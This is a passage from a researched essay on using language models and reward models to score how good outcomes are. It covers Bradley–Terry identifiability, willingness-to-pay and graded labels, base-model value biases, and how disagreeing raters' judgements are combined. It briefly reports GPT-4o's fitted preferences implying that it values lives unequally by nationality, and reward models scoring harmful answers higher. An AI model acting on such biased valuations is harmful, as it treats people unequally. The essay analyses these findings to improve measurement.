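If x is the list of activations and d is this direction with its length set to 1, then x·d measures how far x points in the moral direction. Subtracting (x·d)d removes the moral component. This had unreliable effects, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice, which reverses the component:

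new activations = x − 2(x·d)d

In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the moral component reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. However, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer, and its grammar ratings also improved. Ratings unrelated to value, such as the sizes of animals, did not change. Moral information had evidently been interfering with the model's judgements of price and grammar, although reversing a component is a cruder test than removing it.

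The evidence about grammar is stronger than the evidence about price. People rated the grammar of the same sentences but not their economic value, for which the researchers used retail prices as the correct answers. The prompt asked models for the economic value of each sentence, so a model could reasonably have included the value of a donated kidney as well as that of the watch.

This kind of confusion would distort a score that combines several considerations. Suppose a developer asks one model to rate how well a patient recovered and how much the treatment cost, then combines the two ratings. If the cost rating also reflects how morally good the outcome seems, the combined score counts moral goodness twice. A correlation of 0.98 on moral ratings doesn't show whether this is happening.

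Irrelevant wording can affect a model's moral ratings. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to 4,678 everyday dilemmas. On a seven-point scale, positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. In a separate test on claims from ETHICS, adding an emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human ratings showed no such systematic shift. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, so it may weaken further as models improve.

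### Predicting people's ratings and having preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcomes they preferred, rather than how people would rate them. The models chose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a scale to the choices using the version of Thurstone's method that allows a separate standard deviation for each outcome.

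Larger models' choices fitted a single scale better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

These preferences were coherent, but many people would find them objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues estimated such exchange rates by fitting a curve in which utility depends on the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The bird survey's answers flattened in the same way, which made them a poor guide to amounts.

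Reward models inherit some value biases from their base language models, although they are supposed to predict human judgements regardless of those models' preferences.

It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models over outcomes such as saving the lives of people from particular countries. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. For each task, one prompt offered an outcome near the top of the model's own scale, and another offered one near the bottom. Other language models judged the writing without knowing which outcome had been offered.

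| What the researchers compared | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|
| Highly preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The figure of 51.2% is no better than chance. The models could clearly do better work, since encouragement improved it in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Promising a harmful outcome made their work worse, but offering them something they had said they preferred made no detectable difference.

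A preference may still influence what a model recommends, even if it doesn't affect how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about charitable donations. The accuracy of 94.4% shows that one scale can summarise a model's answers to one type of question, but researchers have to test separately whether that scale predicts anything else.

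### Familiar cases and unfamiliar outcomes

Most of these tests draw their new cases from the same source as the old ones, or use scenarios that resemble a lot of existing text. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios behind the correlation of 0.95 and changed a few words, sometimes only a letter, so that the meaning changed too. Some of the average ratings, on the scale from −4 to 4, were:

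| Original action and the changed version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbour could get in → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Always pays off debts before buying things for themselves → before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
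| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to gain information → took his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

In the first three cases, the model's ratings hardly changed with the new meaning, but in the last they changed slightly more than people's did. Some of the new scenarios are silly, and people disagreed more about them. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model that newer ones have surpassed. But the debt example involves an ordinary moral difference, and the model gave almost its highest rating to someone who pays creditors before feeding their children. Even Centaur, trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, gave answers that differed notably from people's.

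Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to text with similar wording, which doesn't always have a similar meaning. In familiar scenarios, similar wording usually does come with similar meaning, so testing a model on them can't show which one it relies on. Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorised their scenarios, but a model can do well on a scenario it has never seen if its training data included thousands like it.

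A system trained to raise a model's score may produce unfamiliar outcomes. A better test would therefore have people rate unusual outcomes after the model has scored them, and measure how often the model correctly ranks the options within a single decision. Developers could also send unfamiliar cases to human raters, but they would first need a way to identify those cases. Models can't yet do this reliably, since their estimates of their own errors were poorly calibrated in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*.

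## What the number from a reward model means

The fourth assumption is that a reward model's score measures how good an outcome is. To test this, we need to know which features of the scores the human judgements determine.

### What the loss leaves open

Let x be a prompt, or more generally a situation, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for an answer y. In each comparison, a rater preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂. Training reduces

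loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

across all the comparisons, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then search for the policy π with the highest value of

average of r(x, y) − β × average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting policy. Both averages are over the prompts and the answers π gives to them. The second average is the KL divergence.

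The two answers in a comparison always belong to the same prompt. If we add a constant c to the score of every answer to that prompt, it cancels:

(r(x, y₁) + c) − (r(x, y₂) + c) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can be different for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". The constant also doesn't change which policy is best, because it changes the average score of every possible policy by the same amount. A developer who only wants better answers to each prompt can ignore it.

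It matters as soon as someone compares scores from different situations. Suppose raters have compared three outcomes of a flood with each other and three outcomes of a party with each other, but never a flood with a party. These two reward models fit their answers equally well:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood: 10 people die | 3 | −7 |
| Flood: 400 people die | 0 | −10 |
| Flood: 1,000 people die | −3 | −13 |
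| Party: everyone enjoys it | 3 | 3 |
| Party: the food runs out | 0 | 0 |
| Party: the guests leave early | −3 | −3 |

Both models predict that 95% of raters will prefer each outcome to the one below it in the same situation. But Model 1 scores the least bad flood well above the worst party, and Model 2 scores it well below. Other constants could produce any gap between the two situations' scores. A system whose actions decide which situation comes about would need to know how to rank outcomes from different situations, which these comparisons leave out. A rule that alerts a human whenever a score falls below zero would also be arbitrary, because the constants determine which scores are below zero.

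Liu and colleagues suggest either fixing the constant by some convention or using the scores only to compare answers. Setting every prompt's average score to zero, for example, would at least make the numbers reproducible. It would also give floods and parties the same average score.

In practice the constants aren't completely free, because one network scores every prompt. If it learns from the floods that deaths lower the score, it may apply this to parties too and score a party without deaths higher. Liu and colleagues' simplest reward model, a weighted sum of features, shows when this can work. The number of deaths differs between outcomes of the same flood, so the model can learn its weight. But every outcome in the flood comparisons involves a flood, so the weight on that feature cancels. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ResponseRank* that if a dataset compares poems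 only with poems and code only with code, comparisons between the two are "not grounded".

Thurstone avoided this problem by having students compare every crime with every other, so his scale has only one free constant. Comparing every pair isn't necessary, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the items and include wins in both directions. If everyone prefers every party to every flood, the Bradley–Terry model will place the two groups infinitely far apart. The design needs outcomes in between, such as a party where someone breaks a leg and a flood that only ruins a few cellars. People will disagree about those, which keeps the estimated distance between the groups finite.

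Raters would find it odd to compare an answer to a medical question with an answer about cooking, which helps explain why chatbot developers rarely ask them to. Outcomes are easier to compare across situations, so a developer who wants to score outcomes has less reason to avoid asking for such comparisons.

### A reward model and a measure of goodness

The free constant is one of several differences between an ordinary reward model and a measure of how good outcomes are:

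| | Reward model for a chatbot | Measure of outcome goodness |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | a text written in reply to a prompt | the state of the world that results |
| Standard | raters' approval | moral value |
| Scale | differences between answers to one prompt | one interval scale for all situations |
| Range of cases | texts similar to those that raters compared | anything that an action might bring about |

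Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. Raters compare possible replies before anyone has acted on them, and they may prefer a calm, reassuring one. But how good the outcome is depends on whether the person goes to hospital, and the same reply could be harmless for one reader and fatal for another. Even if a reward model predicted the raters' preference perfectly, its score would not show which of these readers had asked.

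Developers can narrow some of these gaps by showing raters descriptions of outcomes instead of replies, and asking which is morally better instead of which they prefer. The sepsis score described earlier is based on what happened to patients and on comparisons between different patients, so it puts their situations on a common scale. But it covers only treatments that doctors have already tried on patients whose records survive. A policy that recommends any other treatment relies on the network's extrapolation.

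A good description also doesn't give the scale a meaningful unit. In the table of floods and parties, the best flood scores 6 points above the worst, and the best party also scores 6 points above the worst. No choice of constants can make these two differences unequal. They reflect how strongly raters agree about the order, and raters agree just as strongly about a spoiled party as about 990 deaths.

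### The argument that comparisons are enough

Training can't always improve every answer at once, so it has to trade some improvements against others. If it could pick the best answer to every prompt separately, it would need only the order of the answers. Otherwise it needs to know how much each improvement matters. The case for getting this from comparisons alone has four premises:

1. A preference lies behind the judgements, and some reward function represents it, so that the better of two policies is the one with the higher average reward.
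2. When a rater compares two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula correctly turns the difference in reward into the probability that the rater picks the better one.
3. There are enough comparisons to estimate those probabilities.
4. Raters' choices are equally noisy for every prompt, so a given difference in score means the same amount everywhere.

A developer can therefore recover the size of every improvement from the comparisons, and training on the recovered scores will find the best available policy.

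Whitfill and Slocum (2025) reject this conclusion in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They accept the first premise and derive it from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, applied to preferences between whole language models. Their main theorem is that no training method that uses only comparisons can always select the most preferred model.

The proof uses two models that give different answers to just two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to one prompt and model B to the other. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case but weigh the prompts differently, so one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Both would produce identical comparisons. A training method that uses only those comparisons must select the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Economists call this a failure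 of identification, because the data fit several preferences equally well.

For example, model A might correct a dangerous medical error in one answer, which adds 100 units of value, while model B improves the style of two other answers, which adds 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall.

Whitfill and Slocum also checked whether such trade-offs occur in real training. They tracked the losses on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the individual losses ended higher than they started.

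The theorem doesn't refute the Bradley–Terry argument by itself, because its developers give consistent answers without any noise, whereas the argument's second premise relies on noise to provide information. Whitfill and Slocum therefore object to that premise separately. They argue that raters would be about as unanimous in preferring an answer without an obvious spelling mistake as in preferring one without dangerous medical advice, which is the same problem as the broken window in the flood example. They also object to the third premise, since real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, which isn't enough to show how often people would choose each.

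A reward model can partly overcome the second problem by learning from similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known true values. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the true and learned distances between items correlated at 0.53, even though the simulated choices contained no noise. Fitting many comparisons with one network evidently recovers some information about strength. But the simulation drew all its pairs at random from a single pool, so it provides little evidence about prompts that nobody compares with each other.

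The proof also depends on asking only about answers to the same prompt. If the two developers had to choose between fixing the medical error and fixing the style, their answers would differ, even though neither would have given a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method also uses only comparisons, between certain outcomes and gambles, and builds an entire interval scale from them. The theorem therefore rules out less than the paper's title suggests. People can reveal amounts through comparisons, but only when asked about trade-offs.

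### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask people for amounts. Five labellers compared pairs of chatbot answers and gave the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The dataset has more than 25,000 of these judgements, and the labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

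The reward model then learns to make the difference between two scores match the stated value w:

loss = average of (r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) − w)²

The new method's squared error on new pairs was 55.92% lower than that of training on comparisons alone. The labellers' numbers therefore contain information that a model can learn but that ordinary training doesn't recover. However, the test favours the new method, because only that method trains for what the test measures, and the result doesn't show that the labellers' numbers are right.

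Three experiments tested whether training on willingness-to-pay amounts produces better models. In the first, Whitfill and Slocum made pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge which model they preferred overall. Training on willingness to pay favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, willingness to pay favoured the preferred model 92% of the time. This is the most direct evidence because the overall preference checks the amounts, though both came from the same labellers.

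In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied exact score differences in place of a human. The policy trained on these differences achieved a 50% higher average score than the one trained only on which answer scored higher. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the other policy did after more than 14,000. Accurate differences are useful, but people make errors when estimating them.

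The third experiment trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the labellers' answers:

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the better answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Only improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

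The pattern fits the theory, since the second model was less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance. But guessing would score 50% on the first test, so neither model had learned much. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The first row became 50% against 65% with a weaker penalty, and both models scored 34% with a stronger one.

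The method assumes that money measures value, so an improvement worth $5 is as good as five improvements worth $1 each. This is plausible for small sums and chatbot answers, but much less so for deaths or disasters, where people soon reach the limit of what they can afford. In the bird study, offers also hardly rose with the number of birds saved. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's values by their standard deviation, which removes differences in overall generosity due to wealth, but also any real differences in how much the labellers care.

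Labellers also didn't have to pay the amounts they gave. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments differed little, but that research can't show whether people know what a better chatbot answer is worth to them. Some labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement set at 1, so those values aren't sums of money. Labellers earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say. On a separate test set, their agreement was still only about 67%.

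Finally, the theory concerns the preference of one person, the model's developer, but five people supplied the data. Each training pair had a value from only one of them. Even perfect data of this kind would measure what the developer wants, which may differ from what is morally good.

### How much better?

A less demanding option is to ask raters whether one answer is slightly or significantly better. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tested a loss that required a score gap of about 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Other developers gave stronger preferences two or three times as much weight. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) that developers chose these numbers by intuition.

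Their method learns the boundaries between grades from the data. Suppose "slightly better" begins at a score difference of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3. If the actual difference is 2, the probability that a rater says "better" is

σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35

The rater chooses "significantly better" with probability 0.27 and "slightly better" with probability 0.20. Training adjusts the scores and boundaries together to make the observed grades as probable as possible.

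On a standard benchmark, the new model put 282 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The average gap between the two scores in a wrongly ordered pair was 0.5 for the new model and 3.8 for the Bradley–Terry model. The gap may be smaller partly because the new model's scores have a smaller scale overall, since its training penalises large boundary values.

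A further test covered models trained in one of the older ways, with the boundaries added afterwards. The best of these predicted the exact grade for 16% of new pairs, compared with 30% for the model that learned everything together. That model was within one grade for 73% of pairs, and none of the others reached 50%. Even though the older methods used the strength of preferences during training, their scores were poor guides to how much better people found an answer.

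Kaufmann and colleagues infer the strength of a preference from response time instead of asking for it, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Their method ranks each person's comparisons by response time and trains the model to give the fastest ones the largest differences. In the simulation without noisy choices, which also used simulated response times, this raised the correlation with the true distances from 0.53 to 0.67.

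Both methods are limited by the comparisons they start from. A rater comparing recipes probably means something different by "significantly better" than a rater comparing evacuation plans.

### Training on absolute ratings

Raters who compare two options also can't say that both are terrible. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had people rate one option at a time. Participants watched video clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots and rated the movement as good or bad. The method also works with more than two grades.

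The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over a clip and rescales the total R so that the rated clips run from 0 to 1. It divides this range into grades, placing the boundaries so that each grade contains as many clips as the person put there. If a grade runs from a to b, the probability that the person chooses it is proportional to

e^(−k(R − a)(R − b))

This is highest halfway between a and b, and a larger k means more consistent ratings. Suppose "bad" runs from 0 to 0.5, "good" runs from 0.5 to 1, and k is 30. A clip at 0.6 then has a 95% probability of being called good. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual ratings as probable as possible.

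Twenty people tried both methods for 30 minutes each. They gave an average of 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, partly because a comparison means watching two clips. The robots trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, and participants found rating less demanding. When one researcher rated clips using different numbers of grades, three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues note that ratings may drift as people get tired, and that the method doesn't distinguish between clips with the same grade.

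*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) extends the same team's earlier method. The earlier loss treats grades as separate categories, without using the fact that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. The newer method trains the model to predict both the category and a number converted from the rating, and learns how much weight to give each prediction. In six simulated control tasks it consistently beat the earlier method, and with a suitable number of grades it also beat training on the task's true reward. However, a program generated all the ratings from that true reward. The conversion to numbers uses a logarithm, which makes the steps between high ratings smaller than those between low ones. Wu and colleagues chose it to keep training stable, so the distances aren't evidence of how people space their ratings.

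Good performance by a trained system doesn't show that its reward model has learned the right amounts of reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated robots and vehicles in ten environments with six kinds of simulated feedback, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. But the correlation between the learned reward and the true one poorly predicted how well the trained system performed. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance even though its learned reward correlated weakly with the true one, while a four-legged robot did poorly despite a high correlation. A developer can therefore get the desired behaviour from a score that poorly measures how good the results are.

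For language models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) ties scores to verbal grades. The reward model gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and its final score is the average weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the answer scores 8.1. The model learns from comparisons and from labels that place bad answers between 1 and 3, normal ones between 4 and 6, and good ones between 7 and 9.

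Experts picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones to test the labels. The model already tended to score the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5 without the labels, but adding them moved the scores towards 7–9 for good answers and 1–3 for bad ones. The labels also halved the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Their effect on how often the model ordered answers correctly was mixed. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of factual and technical correctness, but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on a more general one. The researchers attribute the mixed results to coarse labels, which an AI had assigned with only simple human correction. Careful human labels for role-playing conversations improved the results on every measure.

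Fixed grades largely remove the free constant, because an 8 is supposed to mean "good" whatever the prompt. This works only if raters apply the grades the same way in every situation. Someone who reads about a flood that killed ten people instead of a thousand may well call it a good outcome, meaning good for a flood. The developer would then have the same problem as in the table of floods and parties, but with numbers that look absolute. Raters need instructions to judge all situations by one standard, and preferably examples of each grade from very different situations. Averaging the scores also assumes that the steps from 1 to 9 are equal, which the labels don't establish.

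### Values that come from the base model

Where human judgements don't settle a score, it depends partly on the language model that developers start from when they build the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

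The researchers then compared words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about achievement. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 were about achievement.

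The ten models came from different developers and had different training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the base model. But the same developer trained two of them on the same preferences, and their results suggest that the base model may affect the scores. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

In controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both even after 100,000. The same bias appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma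 models before any reward training.

These experiments mostly concern single words, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may not carry over to judgements of detailed outcomes. But many moral trade-offs involve a choice between similar values. For example, a frail person might have to choose between living independently at some risk and living safely with family but with less control over daily life. If raters have compared few outcomes like these, the score may depend on which company's language model the developer chose.

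Developers can look for this effect by training two reward models on the same judgements from different base models and comparing their scores for new outcomes. Where the scores differ, the judgements weren't enough to determine the score, and those outcomes are good candidates for further human ratings. Agreement is less informative, because different base models learn from much of the same text and may share a bias.

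## Combining the ratings of people who disagree

A developer who trains one reward model on many people's answers has to turn their different scores into one. The fifth assumption is that some way of doing this makes sense. If one person gives an outcome 80 and another gives it 50, there are three possible reasons:

- They use the scale differently. Both think the outcome is fairly good, but one of them rarely gives anything above 60.
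- One of them judged carelessly, perhaps after misreading the description.
- They hold different values. One cares most about a long life and the other about an independent one.

The right response depends on why the raters disagree. It makes sense to correct for how someone uses the scale and to discount a careless answer, but doing either when the raters' values differ would misrepresent what a person thinks. The three cases are hard to tell apart because each can produce the same 80 and 50, and even a careful rater's answers vary from day to day.

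### Three ways to pick a winner

Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a bridge, and three residents rate how good each result would be from 0 to 100. The numbers in brackets are the same ratings, rescaled so that each person's lowest rating becomes 0 and their highest becomes 100.

| | Clinic | School | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 (100) | 60 (60) | 0 (0) |
| Ben | 40 (0) | 48 (80) | 50 (100) |
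| Cleo | 50 (0) | 58 (80) | 60 (100) |
| Average of the original ratings | **63** | 55 | 37 |
| Average of the rescaled ratings | 33 | **73** | 67 |
| Majority contests won | 0 | 1 | **2** |

The clinic has the highest average because Ana uses the whole scale, while Ben and Cleo each use only ten points of it. After rescaling, the school wins, since Ana doesn't hate it and Ben and Cleo like it almost as much as the bridge. But if the residents vote on one pair at a time, the bridge beats each alternative two votes to one.

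The original average is right if Ana really sees ten times as much at stake as Ben does, and rescaling is right if they see the same amount at stake but use the numbers differently. Majority voting ignores how far apart the ratings are, so the bridge would win even if Ben and Cleo thought it only slightly better than the clinic.

### Adjusting for each person's use of the scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how each person uses the scale by fitting a straight line to their ratings:

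rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + error

A generous rater has a high offset. A rater who spreads their ratings widely has a steep slope. With only a few ratings per person, these estimates are unreliable, so Raj pulls each one towards the average for all raters, a technique called partial pooling:

adjusted slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much slopes really vary between people, and V measures the uncertainty in the slope estimated from this person's ratings alone. Suppose the average slope is 10, the slope estimated from one rater's ratings is 20, and τ² is 4. If the rater gave few ratings and V is 12, then w is 0.25 and the adjusted slope is 12.5. If more ratings bring V down to 1, w rises to 0.8 and the adjusted slope to 18. The same procedure adjusts the offsets.

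Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a person's new ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling therefore reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everybody. On a dataset of harm ratings, it reduced the error by 9.7%.

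Most of the improvement on PRISM came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by about 7.5%, while adjusting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%. Offsets matter when people rate different items, because a generous rater's items will look better than a harsh rater's. In the town example, slopes could change the winner but offsets couldn't, because everyone rated everything and an offset would shift all three of a person's ratings equally.

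The adjustment also has drawbacks. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and Raj recommends using it only once a person has given at least five ratings. It pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which could erase the views of a minority that took little part. Because nearly every adjusted slope is positive, the adjustment almost never changes the order in which the model ranks items for a person. The model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly with or without it.

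A shallow slope may also have either of two causes. The rater may share the average rater's values but use a narrow range of numbers, or may hold different values, so that the model's score predicts their ratings poorly. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values. An apparent correction for scale use may therefore partly measure moral disagreement.

### Careless raters and contrary ones

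Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, deal with unreliable raters by learning a trust weight for each one together with the reward model:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−trust × (score of A − score of B)))

A trust weight of 1 gives the usual Bradley–Terry model. With a weight of 0, the probability is always 50%, so the model learns nothing from that person. With a negative weight, each of that person's answers counts as evidence for the opposite answer. In simulated robot-control tasks with some noisy or hostile raters, using these weights produced much better behaviour than trusting everyone equally.

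Reversing the signs of all the scores and trust weights leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show which raters are contrary. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. They also assume that one reward is correct for everybody. In the town example, Ana ranks the three results in the reverse order of Ben and Cleo, so the method would tend to give her a negative weight and count her honest support for the clinic as evidence for the bridge.

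### Whether one person cares more

Ana's ratings span 100 points and Ben's span ten. She may have a sick child and find that the clinic would change her life, or just like extreme numbers. Rescaling their ratings to the same range assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes, but nothing in the ratings supports that assumption.

Watching how Ana and Ben choose between gambles wouldn't help either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each person a separate interval scale, with its own arbitrary zero and unit. If we treat the original ratings as utilities and multiply Ben's by ten, his choices stay the same, but the option with the highest total changes from the clinic to the school. A developer who adds up utilities therefore needs a common unit, but not a common zero, because only the differences between each person's utilities affect which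 total is highest.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions by observation or introspection, and this became the standard view in economics. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against such comparisons under the theory that welfare is getting what one prefers, regardless of how one feels. But people seem to make these comparisons all the time, for instance when a parent gives the last painkiller to the child in more pain. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

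Majority voting avoids the need to compare people's welfare. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) agrees with most specialists that, strictly speaking, groups can reach decisions without such comparisons, but he thinks a broader version of the claim that they need them still holds.

The difficulty depends partly on what the raters are rating. If Ana is reporting how much she would gain, a large gain is a reason to build the clinic. If all three are judging how good each result would be for the town, they are answering the same question, and Ana's strong conviction doesn't make her more likely to be right. If the rating form leaves this unclear, the ratings will mix reports of personal gain with judgments about the town.

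### What one reward model learns from a mixed group

Most developers collect comparisons, which have no personal scales to adjust. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when the people making the comparisons disagree, a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule. An item's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another item in the set.

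A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. Let r(y) be the score of item y, and let σ be the Bradley–Terry formula. The training loss is lowest when, for every item,

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda count of y

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict, and the right side is the win rate in the data. Raising r(y) always raises the left side, so an outcome with a higher score must have a higher Borda count.

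A reward model trained on comparisons can rank answers differently from a ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each user in that 80% majority and raises it by 50 units for each of the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but answers that leave the grant out win 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores them higher.

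The two rankings agree under some conditions, such as when people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every item. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons.

How a Borda count ranks two items also depends on which other items are in the set. Suppose three of five raters prefer outcome X to outcome Y, so X wins 60% of its comparisons and ranks first. Now add Z, a slightly worse version of Y. All five raters prefer Y to Z, and the two who prefer Y to X also prefer Z to X. X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y now wins 70% and ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This is a practical problem for chatbots, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. The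 three raters who favour X could also put it back in first place by falsely saying that Z is better than Y, which would cut Y's win rate to 40%.

Many developers first replace the raters' answers about each pair with the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many other outcomes each outcome beats by majority. X ranks first under this rule with or without Z. This step in preparing the data can therefore decide which outcome wins.

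These results assume that the model can give each item any score. A real model scores all items with one set of parameters, so it can do worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of possible scores for each item, which at least makes disagreement visible. They tested this on a dataset in which raters favored helpful answers in some comparisons and harmless ones in others. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts written to trick chatbots. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68% to 66%. This rule penalizes any answer that raters disagree about, which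 is useful for dangerous requests but would have counted against the Pell Grant.

### How much average utility can be lost

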